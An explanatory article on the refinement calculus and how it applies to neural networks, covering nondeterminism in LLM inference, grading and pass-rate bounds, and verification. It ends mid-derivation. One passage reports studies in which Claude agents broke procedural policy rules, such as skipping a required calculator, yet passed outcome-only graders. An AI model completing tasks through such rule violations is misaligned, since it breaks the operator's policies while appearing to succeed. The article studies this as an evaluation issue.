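# Refining a formal specification into a learned policy

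## How the refinement calculus turns a specification into a program

The refinement calculus is a notation and a set of rules for deriving a program from a formal specification. It uses one language for both specifications, which describe what a program must achieve, and ordinary code, which describes how a machine achieves it. This language includes some programs too abstract for any computer to run. A developer starts with the specification and refines it in small steps until only executable instructions remain. Each step carries a proof obligation, a logical statement whose proof shows that the new version can safely replace the old one. By the end, the developer has both the program and a proof that it is correct.

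A refinement derivation need not end in a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input. Refinement reduces nondeterminism, but a developer may stop while free choices remain in the code, as long as every outcome of every choice is acceptable.

### Origins

Edsger Dijkstra and Niklaus Wirth developed stepwise refinement in the late 1960s and early 1970s, at first as a careful design practice with no formal system behind it. *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) supplied much of the later mathematics. A guarded command is a list of instructions that may run only if a condition, called the guard, is true. If several guards are true, any one of their lists may run. Dijkstra admitted to "a considerable mental resistance" to this idea, because he had worked on hardware where a program that behaved differently on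 a second run usually meant the machine was broken.

The calculus proper began with Back's doctoral thesis at the University of Helsinki, *On the correctness of refinement steps in program development* (Back, 1978). The revised version, *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements* (Back, 1980), explains the motive, which was that real refinement steps are often far from trivial, so intuition is a poor judge of whether they preserve correctness. Back defined refinement as a relation between programs, provable in a fixed logic, and put specifications and programs in the same language. A decade after the thesis, an Oxford group that wanted to develop code from specifications in the Z notation gave the calculus the form used here. *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) collects that work, including Morgan's paper of the same year on the specification statement. Joe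 Morris independently extended Back's work in the same way.

The ideas are still in use. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (Absar, 2026) describes the stages of an AI model compiler as a chain of refinements. It also mentions work by Cai and colleagues that builds Morgan's laws into a code generator driven by a language model.

### Specification statements

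Take a shop whose assistant receives a price v in euros and the number of days d since purchase, and returns a refund r in euros. A state is the values of all variables at one moment, here v, d and r, so it includes both the input and the output. The shop's rule for refunds is

S0 = r:[10 ≤ v ≤ 200 ∧ 0 ≤ d ≤ 30, 0 ≤ r ≤ v]

A specification statement has the general form w:[pre, post]. The precondition pre describes the starting states the statement covers, the postcondition post describes the acceptable final states, and the frame w lists the variables that may change. When a program that meets the statement starts in a state satisfying pre, it must finish in a state satisfying post and change only variables in w.

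For a €50 item returned after 12 days, S0 allows any refund from €0 to €50. For an item returned after 45 days, the precondition is false and S0 guarantees nothing, so a program could pay out €1,000 or run forever without violating it. If the frame included v, a program could satisfy 0 ≤ r ≤ v by refunding €300 and changing the recorded price to match. Morgan (1990), in *Programming from Specifications*, treats the whole statement as a contract between a client, who relies on the postcondition, and a programmer, who relies on the precondition.

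In a postcondition, the subscript 0 marks a variable's initial value, so x:[true, x = x₀ + 1] specifies a program that adds one to x.

### Weakest preconditions

Dijkstra's main tool was the weakest precondition. For a program S and a postcondition R, wp(S, R) is the set of starting states from which S is certain to finish in a state satisfying R. A logical condition describes that set, so the calculus can handle programs by manipulating formulas. For an assignment x := E, and for one program followed by another, the rules are

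wp(x := E, R) = R[E/x]

wp(S; T, R) = wp(S, wp(T, R))

where R[E/x] is R with E written in place of x. If the program is r := v and the postcondition is r ≥ 5, the weakest precondition is v ≥ 5.

Morgan's contribution was to give a specification statement a weakest precondition of its own, exactly as if it were code:

wp(w:[pre, post], R) = pre ∧ (∀w · post ⇒ R)

The first part limits the formula to states where the statement guarantees something. The second requires R to hold in every final state that post allows. (If post mentions old values, the current names replace the subscripted ones at the end.) For S0 and the postcondition r ≥ 5, the formula is false for every starting state, because S0 always allows a refund of zero. S0 therefore can't guarantee a customer at least €5, whatever the price of the item.

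### Demonic choice

The universal quantifier in that formula encodes a pessimistic attitude to choice. S0 leaves the size of the refund open, and whoever relies on S0 must assume the least convenient refund it permits. This is demonic choice: nothing is known about how the choice falls, so correctness has to hold in the worst case. For a program S ⊓ T, which runs either S or T,

wp(S ⊓ T, R) = wp(S, R) ∧ wp(T, R)

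Both alternatives must reach R. No probabilities are involved, and a choice made with stated probabilities needs a different calculation.

In Absar's compiler example, one rewriting rule groups the sum a + b + c as (a + b) + c and another groups it as a + (b + c). The results can differ in low-precision arithmetic. Since the compiler may apply either rule, its author must show that both results are acceptable or weaken the contract to allow either grouping.

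### The refinement order

With weakest preconditions for specifications and code alike, one definition covers every comparison between them. T refines S, written S ⊑ T, when

wp(S, R) ⇒ wp(T, R) for every postcondition R

S ⊑ T means that T guarantees everything S guarantees, and perhaps more, so T can replace S anywhere. In *Refinement*, Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock give an equivalent definition in terms of choice: S ⊑ T exactly when S ⊓ T = S. Informally, T introduces no behaviour that S does not allow. The two definitions are equivalent because, by the rule for ⊓, adding T as an alternative leaves wp(S, R) unchanged for every R exactly when wp(S, R) implies wp(T, R) for every R.

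A refinement can improve on the original by removing a choice or by working from more starting states, and a small example from Morgan and colleagues does both. Program P halves x if x is even and divides it by three if x is a multiple of three. When x is 6, both guards are true, so P may produce 3 or 2. When x is 7, neither is true and P fails. Program Q halves x if x is even and otherwise divides it by three, discarding any remainder. Q always produces 3 from 6, and it finishes even when x is 7, so P ⊑ Q.

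Checking every possible R would be hopeless in practice. Fortunately Morgan and colleagues prove that when S is a specification statement, one check is enough. If P changes only w, and post does not mention old values, then

w:[pre, post] ⊑ P exactly when pre ⇒ wp(P, post)

The right-hand side is the ordinary notion of a correct program, so *Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997) treats correctness as the special case of refinement in which a program refines a specification.

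### Feasibility

Some specifications ask for the impossible. A specification statement is feasible when it has at least one acceptable outcome for every state its precondition allows:

pre ⇒ (∃w · post)

S0 is feasible, since r = 0 always works. Now suppose a manager requires refunds within €5 of the price and also caps them at €100:

r:[10 ≤ v ≤ 200 ∧ 0 ≤ d ≤ 30, v − 5 ≤ r ≤ v ∧ r ≤ 100]

For a €150 item, the refund must be at least €145 and at most €100, which no program can satisfy. This statement still refines S0, because any refund that satisfied the new postcondition would also satisfy the old one.

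The specification w:[true, false], which always finishes and establishes the postcondition false, is at the far end of the refinement order. It refines every program, but cannot itself be refined into code. Dijkstra had ruled out such specifications, called miracles, with the Law of the Excluded Miracle, wp(S, false) = false, which holds for everything a computer can run. The Oxford group deliberately readmitted them, comparing them to negative numbers, which have no place in counting but make arithmetic simpler.

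The laws of the calculus need no feasibility test at every step, which is convenient but means that a developer may carry on for some time after a fatal mistake. Suppose the aim is to set x to 0, and the developer decides that the last instruction will be x := y. The earlier code must then make y equal to 0 while changing only x. The laws permit that decision, but no code can implement the remaining piece, so the derivation stalls and cannot end in wrong code.

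### The laws

A developer could justify each step from the definition of wp, but the calculus offers ready-made laws. The table lists the seven that matter here and what the developer must prove to use each one.

| Law | Step | Proof obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the precondition | w:[pre, post] ⊑ w:[pre′, post] | pre ⇒ pre′ |
| Strengthen the postcondition | w:[pre, post] ⊑ w:[pre, post′] | pre ∧ post′ ⇒ post |
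| Introduce an assignment | w:[pre, post] ⊑ w := E | pre ⇒ post[E/w] |
| Split into a sequence | w:[pre, post] ⊑ w:[pre, mid]; w:[mid, post] | None at this step; code must later meet both halves |
| Split into cases | w:[pre, post] ⊑ if G → w:[pre ∧ G, post] ▯ H → w:[pre ∧ H, post] fi | pre ⇒ G ∨ H |
| Introduce a loop | w:[inv, inv ∧ ¬G] ⊑ do G → w:[inv ∧ G, inv ∧ 0 ≤ V < V₀] od | None at this step; the loop body must preserve inv and lower V |
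| Change the data representation | Replace the variable x by z, where x = af(z) | Each new operation, seen through af, gives a result the old one allowed; the starting value of z represents an allowed starting value of x |

The table leaves out some bookkeeping for old values. For instance, if pre mentions a variable in the frame, then in the obligation for strengthening, pre refers to that variable's old value.

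The first law weakens the precondition while the second strengthens the postcondition, and this difference confuses many newcomers. A better program works from more starting states, so its precondition is weaker, and it allows fewer final states, so its postcondition is stronger. A proof using the second law can assume the precondition, because the new postcondition has to imply the old one only in the states that the specification covers.

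To use the loop law, the developer must invent an invariant and a variant. The invariant inv is a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. The variant V is a whole-number expression that every pass makes smaller without taking it below zero, so the loop must stop. V₀ is the value of V at the start of a pass. When the loop stops, its guard G is false, so inv ∧ ¬G holds. To apply the law to an arbitrary specification, the developer first proves pre ⇒ inv and pre ∧ inv ∧ ¬G ⇒ post, using the first two laws.

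Morgan and colleagues apply the laws to whole-number square roots. Given sq ≥ 0, the program must find the whole number rt with rt² ≤ sq < (rt + 1)². The developer adds a second variable ru and strengthens the postcondition to rt² ≤ sq < ru² together with rt + 1 = ru. The sequence law then splits the task into two parts. The first establishes the invariant 0 ≤ rt < ru ∧ rt² ≤ sq < ru² with the assignment rt, ru := 0, sq + 1. The second becomes a loop that runs while rt + 1 ≠ ru, with variant ru − rt. Its body takes a midpoint rm between rt and ru, then sets rt := rm if rm² ≤ sq and ru := rm otherwise. Starting from sq = 10, the pair (rt, ru) goes from (0, 11) to (0, 5), (2, 5), (3, 5) and finally (3, 4), so the answer is 3. Each line comes with its own proof obligation, so the developer does not have to guess the program and verify it afterwards.

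The order ⊑ cannot directly compare the versions before and after a change of data representation, because they have different variables. In an example from Cavalcanti and colleagues, a programmer wants to store a set s as a sequence t. An abstraction function links the two by mapping each sequence to the set of its elements. Adding a new element e to the set becomes appending e to the sequence, and the proof shows that the elements of the longer sequence are the old elements plus e. The shop could likewise store refunds as a whole number of cents c, with r = c/100, and prove each operation on c correct against the corresponding operation on r.

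### Why the steps add up

Stepwise refinement depends on two properties of the order. One is transitivity, which means that if S ⊑ T and T ⊑ U, then S ⊑ U. A developer therefore only has to prove that each version refines the one before it. The chain S0 ⊑ S1 ⊑ … ⊑ Sn then gives S0 ⊑ Sn, with no separate proof comparing the final code with the original specification.

Monotonicity means that if S ⊑ T, and F(S) is a larger program containing S, then F(S) ⊑ F(T), where F(T) is the same program with T in place of S. Suppose the shop's program runs S0 and then executes till := till − r, where till is the cash in the drawer. If the drawer held at least v at the start, no refund that S0 permits can take it below zero. By monotonicity, this remains true when a programmer replaces S0 with any refinement of it, so nobody has to prove it again. Different people can therefore refine different parts of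 a program separately.

Transitivity follows from the definition of ⊑, since implication is transitive. Monotonicity depends on the programming language. It holds for sequences, cases and loops in Dijkstra's language, but Cavalcanti and colleagues point out that it fails in object-oriented languages when the surrounding program refers to a class's private attributes, because a refined class may not have the same ones.

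### Deriving the refund program

The shop wants to be more generous than S0 requires, so the developer begins by strengthening the postcondition:

S1 = r:[10 ≤ v ≤ 200 ∧ 0 ≤ d ≤ 30, v − 5 ≤ r ≤ v]

The obligation is to prove that, under the precondition, v − 5 ≤ r ≤ v implies 0 ≤ r ≤ v. The upper bounds are the same. For the lower bound, v ≥ 10 gives r ≥ 5, so r ≥ 0. The proof needs the precondition because, with a price of €3, a refund of −€1 would satisfy the new postcondition but violate the old one. After this step, the customer who wanted at least €5 is guaranteed to get it, because wp(S1, r ≥ 5) equals S1's precondition.

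Next the shop extends the return period to 60 days, which weakens the precondition:

S2 = r:[10 ≤ v ≤ 200 ∧ 0 ≤ d ≤ 60, v − 5 ≤ r ≤ v]

The obligation is that the old precondition implies the new one, and any d between 0 and 30 is certainly between 0 and 60.

The last step introduces the assignment r := v. Substituting v for r in the postcondition gives the obligation

10 ≤ v ≤ 200 ∧ 0 ≤ d ≤ 60 ⇒ v − 5 ≤ v ≤ v

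which is true. Hence S0 ⊑ S1 ⊑ S2 ⊑ r := v, and by transitivity the one-line program refines the shop's original rule.

The order of the steps can matter. Suppose the shop also wanted to accept items cheaper than €10. It could weaken the precondition to 0 ≤ v ≤ 200 after changing the postcondition, because S0 places no requirement on those items. If it weakened the precondition first, the strengthening step would be invalid, because a price of €3 would satisfy the precondition and the −€1 refund would become a counterexample.

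Software can check such steps. Koenig and Leino (2016), in *Programming Language Features for Refinement*, added support for them to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny has a statement that sets a variable to any value satisfying a given condition, and a later module may replace it with an ordinary assignment. The verifier then checks that the assigned value satisfies the condition, without repeating the earlier proofs. In their example, the sorting algorithm QuickSort, the pivot may first be at any position in the range, and a later module gives a specific rule for picking it.

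The program r := v is deterministic, but S2 did not force that on the developer. Suppose the shop keeps back €5 on later returns:

if d ≤ 30 → r := v ▯ d ≥ 30 → r := v − 5 fi

The case law requires at least one guard to be true whenever the precondition holds, and one always is. The first branch sets r to v and the second sets it to v − 5. Both values are within the permitted range, so this program also refines S2. It is finished code in Dijkstra's language. On day 30 both guards are true, so the customer may receive either amount. The program is then certain to establish "r = v or r = v − 5", but not certain to establish either equation alone. Morgan and colleagues allow an implementation to settle such a choice "either consistently or even varying from one execution to the next". Dijkstra left it "entirely to the circumstances" whether such choices are eventually removed mechanically or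 by the programmer, who might remove only some of them.

A learned policy is a neural network that maps an input to an output or an action, and whose numerical parameters come from training rather than from a derivation. In the shop, such a network will replace r := v, taking v and d as inputs and returning r.

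## Why the same network can give different outputs

Once training ends, a network's parameters are fixed, so exact arithmetic would give one result for each input. But the shop's assistant might refund €50 for a €50 item in the morning and €47 for an identical item in the afternoon. S2 allows both amounts. Whether the developer can prove that every refund will be acceptable depends on what causes the difference. The developer knows the exact probabilities for some causes of variation, only limits on the probabilities for others, and nothing about them for the rest. One cause, the random seed used in training, has its effect before the program runs.

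Most of the measurements concern language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on all the text so far. Suppose the shop's assistant is a language model that outputs the refund as text.

### Sampling

For each possible next token i, the network computes a score zᵢ, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws a token at random according to them:

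P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probabilities spread. If the only candidates are "50" with logit 2 and "47" with logit 0, then "50" has a probability of 0.88 at T = 1, 0.98 at T = 0.5 and 0.73 at T = 2. At temperature zero the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest logit.

Setting the temperature to zero can also shift the average result. *GYROval* (2026) describes a true/false example in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the expected value from 2/3 to 3/4. At temperature 0, the network always gives the likelier answer, which rounds each probability to 1 or 0, and the rounding errors need not cancel.

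### Rounding and batch size

A model often gives different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero. The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, as in Absar's compiler example, because the computer rounds after each addition. With three significant digits, adding 100, 0, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding them in pairs gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

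Servers change the order of addition because they process many users' requests together in batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a routine that sums four numbers per request on two processors. With one request, the routine splits the numbers between the processors and adds them in pairs. With four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds their numbers from left to right. A request with the numbers above would therefore get 101 on a quiet server and 100 on a busy one.

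Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identified changing batch sizes as the main reason that language models' outputs vary at temperature zero. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then switched to batch-invariant routines, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 outputs were identical.

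The lab pointed out that a graphics processor repeating the same multiplication on the same data returns the same bits every time. It therefore disagreed with the many people who had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. In one exception, reported in *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a rerun within a single process matched the original bit for bit at only 30% of positions. One library's attention routine caused the mismatch, and disabling it made reruns identical.

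A tiny numerical difference can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch they diverged almost immediately because the model was reading different text.

A model's wording changes much more often than its final answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed nearly all of this variation.

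### The cost of repeatable inference

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they can't use the fastest order of addition for each batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention routine. Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for the serving software SGLang. Gond and colleagues found that this mode cut throughput by 24–36%. It also slows down other requests on the same server. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed repeatable output, total throughput fell by 56%.

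Newer systems have reduced the cost considerably.

| Source | Method | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| Gond and colleagues | Generate text normally, recompute it in fixed-size windows, and discard tokens that don't match | Median delay 3% above standard when 2% of requests need repeatable output |
| Zhao and colleagues | Process each prompt alone, then pad every batch to the same size | 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant routines |
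| Xin and colleagues | Keep the fast routines, but fix the settings that select among them | 1.04–1.17 times the standard time per token, against 1.67–10.3 times for existing deterministic modes |

Padding wastes most of the computation when few requests are active, and fixed settings suit only the traffic they were tuned for. In one of Xin and colleagues' tests, tuning for the wrong traffic made the computation take 4.17 times as long. The Chinese lab DeepSeek built batch-invariant routines into an entire production model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal.

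A deterministic mode can also give different outputs for the same input. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving systems while varying the batch, the way the server divided the prompt, and its reuse of earlier work. On Gemma3-4B, every configuration produced mismatches in every category. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons and has a machine-checked proof of determinism, but the proof covers only a fixed model, software and hardware. *IsoMoE* (2026) notes that changing the number or type of graphics processors may change the output even at temperature zero.

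### Mixture-of-experts routing

A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and activates only the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last available slot, a rounding difference can change which one is activated, and the layer then computes something quite different.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the routers in Qwen3-30B-A3B choose different experts for the same text. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with one program and passed the same text through another. About 10% of router choices differed, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. These figures come from two programs running the same model, so they don't give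 the rate for repeated runs of one program.

Other users' requests can also affect routing directly, without rounding. Some models limit how many tokens each expert may process per batch. In the image models of *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), the limit is round(kNPC/E), for N images of P tokens each, k experts per token, E experts and a slack factor C. With four images of 100 tokens, one expert per token, eight experts and no slack (C = 1), each expert can process 50 tokens. If the router sends 60 to one expert, it leaves ten unprocessed, and whether a particular token is among them depends on the rest of the batch. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) saves time by picking some experts because other requests in the batch are already using them. Batch-invariant arithmetic can't remove this variation, because the output depends on the other requests even in exact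 arithmetic.

### Updates and tool results

A provider may change the model or its system prompt, the hidden instructions placed before the user's text, without telling anyone. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make its programming assistant, Claude Code, less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. It was one of three changes behind six weeks of complaints, and according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the model weights had not changed. Each change affected different users at different times, so Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

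Outsiders can sometimes detect such changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 online model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. Because those probabilities fluctuate even without such changes, the researchers compared averages before and after each point in time. They found 37 likely changes, but had no confirmation from the providers.

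A network's output can change because a tool returns a different result. If the assistant looks up a price in the shop's catalogue, and someone edits that price between two runs, the network receives a different v even though the customer's message is the same. Its output may then change even if the network is perfectly repeatable.

### The training seed

Training starts from random parameters and presents the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the loss (the model's average prediction error) varied across five runs of a small language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did.

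Networks whose average errors differ this little can still behave very differently on some inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that image classifiers that differed only in their seed could score similarly on ordinary test data but perform very differently on corrupted images. The training data did not determine how the network should handle those images. If the shop's past refunds include few expensive items, one seed might produce a network that refunds €178 on a €180 item, and another a network that refunds €170. Both could fit the data about equally well, but only the €178 refund satisfies S2.

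Picking the seed with the best test score does not reliably give a better network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found pairs of seeds that differed by more than one percentage point in test accuracy, but a seed's advantage on the test set had almost no correlation with its accuracy on new data.

### Four classes of variation

The calculus needs to know what a developer can assume about each choice.

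| Cause | What varies | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling above temperature zero | The random draw | A fixed, known distribution |
| Rounding, including expert swaps that it causes | The order of additions | A distribution known only within bounds |
| Routing that depends on other requests | Who else is using the server | A choice about which nothing is known |
| Model and prompt updates | The provider's decisions | A choice about which nothing is known |
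| Tool results | Outside data | A choice about which nothing is known |
| Training seed | Initial parameters and data order | A choice made once, at design time |

Sampling belongs in the first row only if the logits are exact. If rounding can move each logit by at most δ, each token's probability can change by a factor of at most exp(2δ/T), or about 2% for δ = 0.01 and T = 1. At temperature zero, the top token is certain to be chosen if it leads by more than 2δ. If the lead is smaller, either of the top two tokens may appear, and the developer has to treat the result as a demonic choice between them. Expert swaps make useful bounds harder to find, because a tiny change in the router's scores can cause a large change in the logits.

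Demonic choice can handle an unknown decision only if the developer knows the alternatives. If an update might replace the network with anything, one of the alternatives guarantees nothing, and by the rule for ⊓ the weakest precondition is false for every postcondition. The developer must either stay on a fixed version or require every new version to meet the specification. The developer can handle an unknown tool result by making it part of the state. The precondition 10 ≤ v ≤ 200 then applies to whatever price the catalogue returns, and the assistant has to give an acceptable refund for every price in that range.

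The seed's effect resembles an ordinary refinement decision. Let N₁, …, Nₖ be the networks that training could produce. Before training, the developer has in effect the program N₁ ⊓ … ⊓ Nₖ, and training selects one of them, say N₃. This is a valid refinement, because N₃ guarantees everything that all the networks guarantee. Fixing the pivot rule in QuickSort is the same kind of step, except that the programmer makes that choice deliberately. But a proof already covers every possible pivot in QuickSort, and nobody has proved that every Nᵢ satisfies S2. If even one doesn't, N₁ ⊓ … ⊓ Nₖ does not refine S2, and the developer has to establish separately that N₃ does. Once the shop installs N₃, the seed causes no further variation until someone retrains the network.

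### Repeatable is not the same as correct

Suppose that, for a €50 item, the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to a €60 refund and 0.4 to a €50 refund. At temperature zero, with repeatable arithmetic, it will overpay every time. The refund program with two guards can give different outputs on day 30 but always satisfies S2. Determinism therefore neither guarantees that a program satisfies its postcondition nor is required for it to do so. Qin and colleagues give an extreme example of a deterministic program that fails its postcondition, an inference system that returns zeros whatever the input.

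Measurements also show that repeatability and accuracy are independent. In Xin and colleagues' mathematics test, SGLang's deterministic mode produced identical text at every load, with an accuracy of 93.63%, so it got the same 84 problems wrong each time. GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, and its test cases could differ from run to run. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that its success rate was still close to 96% in each of three runs on 43 software requirements.

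Repeatability does help with debugging. A developer who finds a bad refund can reproduce it exactly and look for the cause.

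## Strengthening postconditions and weakening preconditions

The first two steps of the refund derivation still hold when a network N replaces r := v. Their proof obligations only compare written conditions, which do not refer to the program that calculates the refund. The hard part is proving S2 ⊑ N, which is a claim about the trained network itself. If a developer can prove it, S0 ⊑ N follows by transitivity, as it did for the assignment.

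The same two obligations appear in contracts for systems that run indefinitely. An assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption A about a component's surroundings with a guarantee G about the component. In *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), a new contract (A, G) refines an old one (A′, G′) when

(A′ ⇒ A) ∧ (A′ ∧ G ⇒ G′)

The first half weakens the precondition and the second strengthens the postcondition. The conditions here describe infinite sequences of states, so the implications are harder to check than those for refunds. The paper's algorithm never accepts a false refinement, but it can miss a true one, so a negative answer means only that it found no proof.

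### Specifications as tests

In an evaluation, the range of test inputs corresponds to the precondition of a specification statement, and the grader, which marks each output as a pass or a fail, corresponds to the postcondition. Strengthening the postcondition makes the grader stricter, and weakening the precondition widens the range of inputs. A network that passes the harder test on every input also passes the easier one on every input. If N always refunds within €5 of the price for returns up to 60 days, the shop doesn't need a separate test for negative refunds in the first 30 days.

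Every run that satisfies a stricter grader's postcondition, post′, also satisfies post. This is true of each run separately, so it applies even when the network passes only some of the time. On the same inputs, the pass rate for post is therefore at least as high as for post′. If 97% of refunds are within €5 of the price, at least 97% are between zero and the price.

A stricter grader can produce a far lower pass rate, as happened with τ²-bench, a benchmark in which language models handle customer-service requests. The benchmark's own grader checks the outcome, mainly the final state of a database. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) regraded recorded runs, adding 37 rules taken from the policies that the agents had to follow. A run had to satisfy both the original grader and the new rules, so the combined postcondition was stronger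 by construction. The share of tasks on which Claude 3.7 passed all four attempts fell from 25–60%, depending on the domain, to zero.

Most of that collapse came from one policy rule, which forbids an agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in 97–99% of its passing runs. When Xiao and colleagues removed it, the scores in the three domains rose to 59%, 26% and 19%. A developer who strengthens a postcondition by adding many clauses at once should therefore check which clause causes the failures before concluding that the agent is unreliable.

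*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found the same pattern in an earlier model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of the 58 runs where it had a perfect score. In some runs the agent skipped the required calculator and wrote out sums such as "$248 + $259 = $507". That sum is correct, so a grader that checks only the outcome passes the run. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a task completed through such violations a "corrupt success". A specification statement can exclude corrupt successes if the state includes a log of the agent's actions. The postcondition can then require, for instance, that an approval appears in the log before any refund.

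### Typical inputs

Developers can rarely test a network on every input, so they usually draw inputs from a distribution, such as last month's requests, and measure the share of runs that pass. But the precondition law applies only to predicates, which are conditions that are either true or false of each input. "A typical request" is not a predicate because it isn't clearly true or false of a €140 item returned after 41 days, so developers can't prove that it implies a weaker condition.

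Researchers who verify networks mathematically have the same difficulty. They want guarantees for the inputs that a network will actually encounter, which they call the data manifold. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that in most cases this set has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a small region around each training input. For a network f and a training input x̂, a typical requirement is

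‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

where the double bars measure distance. This is a proper specification to which both laws apply: a larger ε weakens the precondition and a smaller δ strengthens the postcondition. But a new customer's request may lie outside all the regions, and then the specification guarantees nothing about it.

A pass rate over a distribution gives a weaker kind of information, and a short calculation shows how weak. Let p be the overall pass rate. Take any group of inputs that makes up a share m of the distribution, and let q be the failure rate inside the group and s the failure rate outside it. Then

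1 − p = mq + (1 − m)s

Since s can't be negative, mq is at most 1 − p. A failure rate also can't exceed 1, so

q ≤ min(1, (1 − p)/m)

The group reaches this limit when as many of the failures as possible fall inside it.

| Group's share of inputs | Highest possible failure rate at 99% overall | Highest possible failure rate at 99.9% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 2% | 50% | 5% |
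| 1% | 100% | 10% |

Suppose 1% of the shop's returns are items costing €180 or more, and the network refunds €10 too little for each one. If it handles all other returns correctly, its pass rate is 99%, but every customer who returns one of these items gets a refund that violates S2.

The bound also measures how much the precondition law weakens when a test replaces a proof. A proof that covers returns up to 60 days also covers returns up to 30 days. Suppose instead that the shop knows only that N passes on 99% of returns up to 60 days. The failure rate on returns in the first 30 days could then be as high as 1.25% if they make up 80% of the total, or 10% if they make up only 10%. A test on a wide range of inputs therefore supports a weaker claim about a narrower range, and the claim gets weaker as the narrower range becomes rarer. Only a pass rate of exactly 100% avoids this loss, because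 the bound is then zero for every group with a positive share.

The bound is a worst case, and how close a real group comes to it depends on what causes the failures. If sampling makes every input fail 1% of the time, every group of inputs has a failure rate of 1%. If the network is deterministic, each input either always passes or always fails, so the failing inputs form a group with a failure rate of 100%. This matters to the shop if that group coincides with a recognisable category, such as expensive items.

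*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) gives a statistical procedure for estimating the worst performance over all subpopulations above a chosen size, such as 20% of the data, so developers don't have to guess in advance which group will do badly. The guarantee doesn't cover smaller groups, and for large groups the simple bound from the overall pass rate may already be good enough. With a 99% pass rate, no group containing 20% of inputs can fail more than 5% of the time.

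Developers can also name the groups that matter and set a pass mark for each. A group such as v ≥ 180 is an ordinary predicate, unlike "typical". *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives a constructed example of an agent that approves product reviews. A change to its prompt raises the number of passing cases from 182 to 191 out of 200. (Song gives the new rate as 93.5%, but the group counts add up to 95.5%.) Twenty of the cases contain personal data, which the old agent never published and the changed agent publishes in three cases. The change would meet an overall pass mark, but it fails under Song's method, which sets a pass mark for each scenario and requires 100% for safety rules.

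### Data refinement and the embedding gap

The law for changing the data representation needs a relation between the old variables and the new ones. This relation is easy to write for a simple refund network. If the network receives the price v and the number of days d as inputs a and b, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then the relation is v = 200a and d = 60b.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, designed a language for this kind of translation. A developer writes the specification in the units of the problem, and a compiler rewrites it in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. Their model of the whole system has an embedding function e, which turns objects in the problem into vectors, the network f, and an unembedding function u, which turns the output vector back into something meaningful. The surrounding program s uses the combination u ∘ f ∘ e, meaning e first, then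 f, then u. To prove that the whole program has a property Ψ, the developer finds a property Φ of the component and a property Ξ of the bare network, and proves

∀h · Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h))

∀g · Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)

Ξ(f)

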